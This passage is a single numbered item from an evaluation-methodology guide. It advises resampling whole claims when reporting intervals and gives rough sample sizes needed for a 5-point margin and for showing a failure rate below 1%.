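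6. **Report intervals that respect shared topics.** Resample whole claims instead of single responses. About 400 independent requests give a margin of 5 points for a rate near 50%, and about 300 without a failure are needed to show that a rate is below 1%. Extra money is usually better spent on new claims than on more responses to the old ones.
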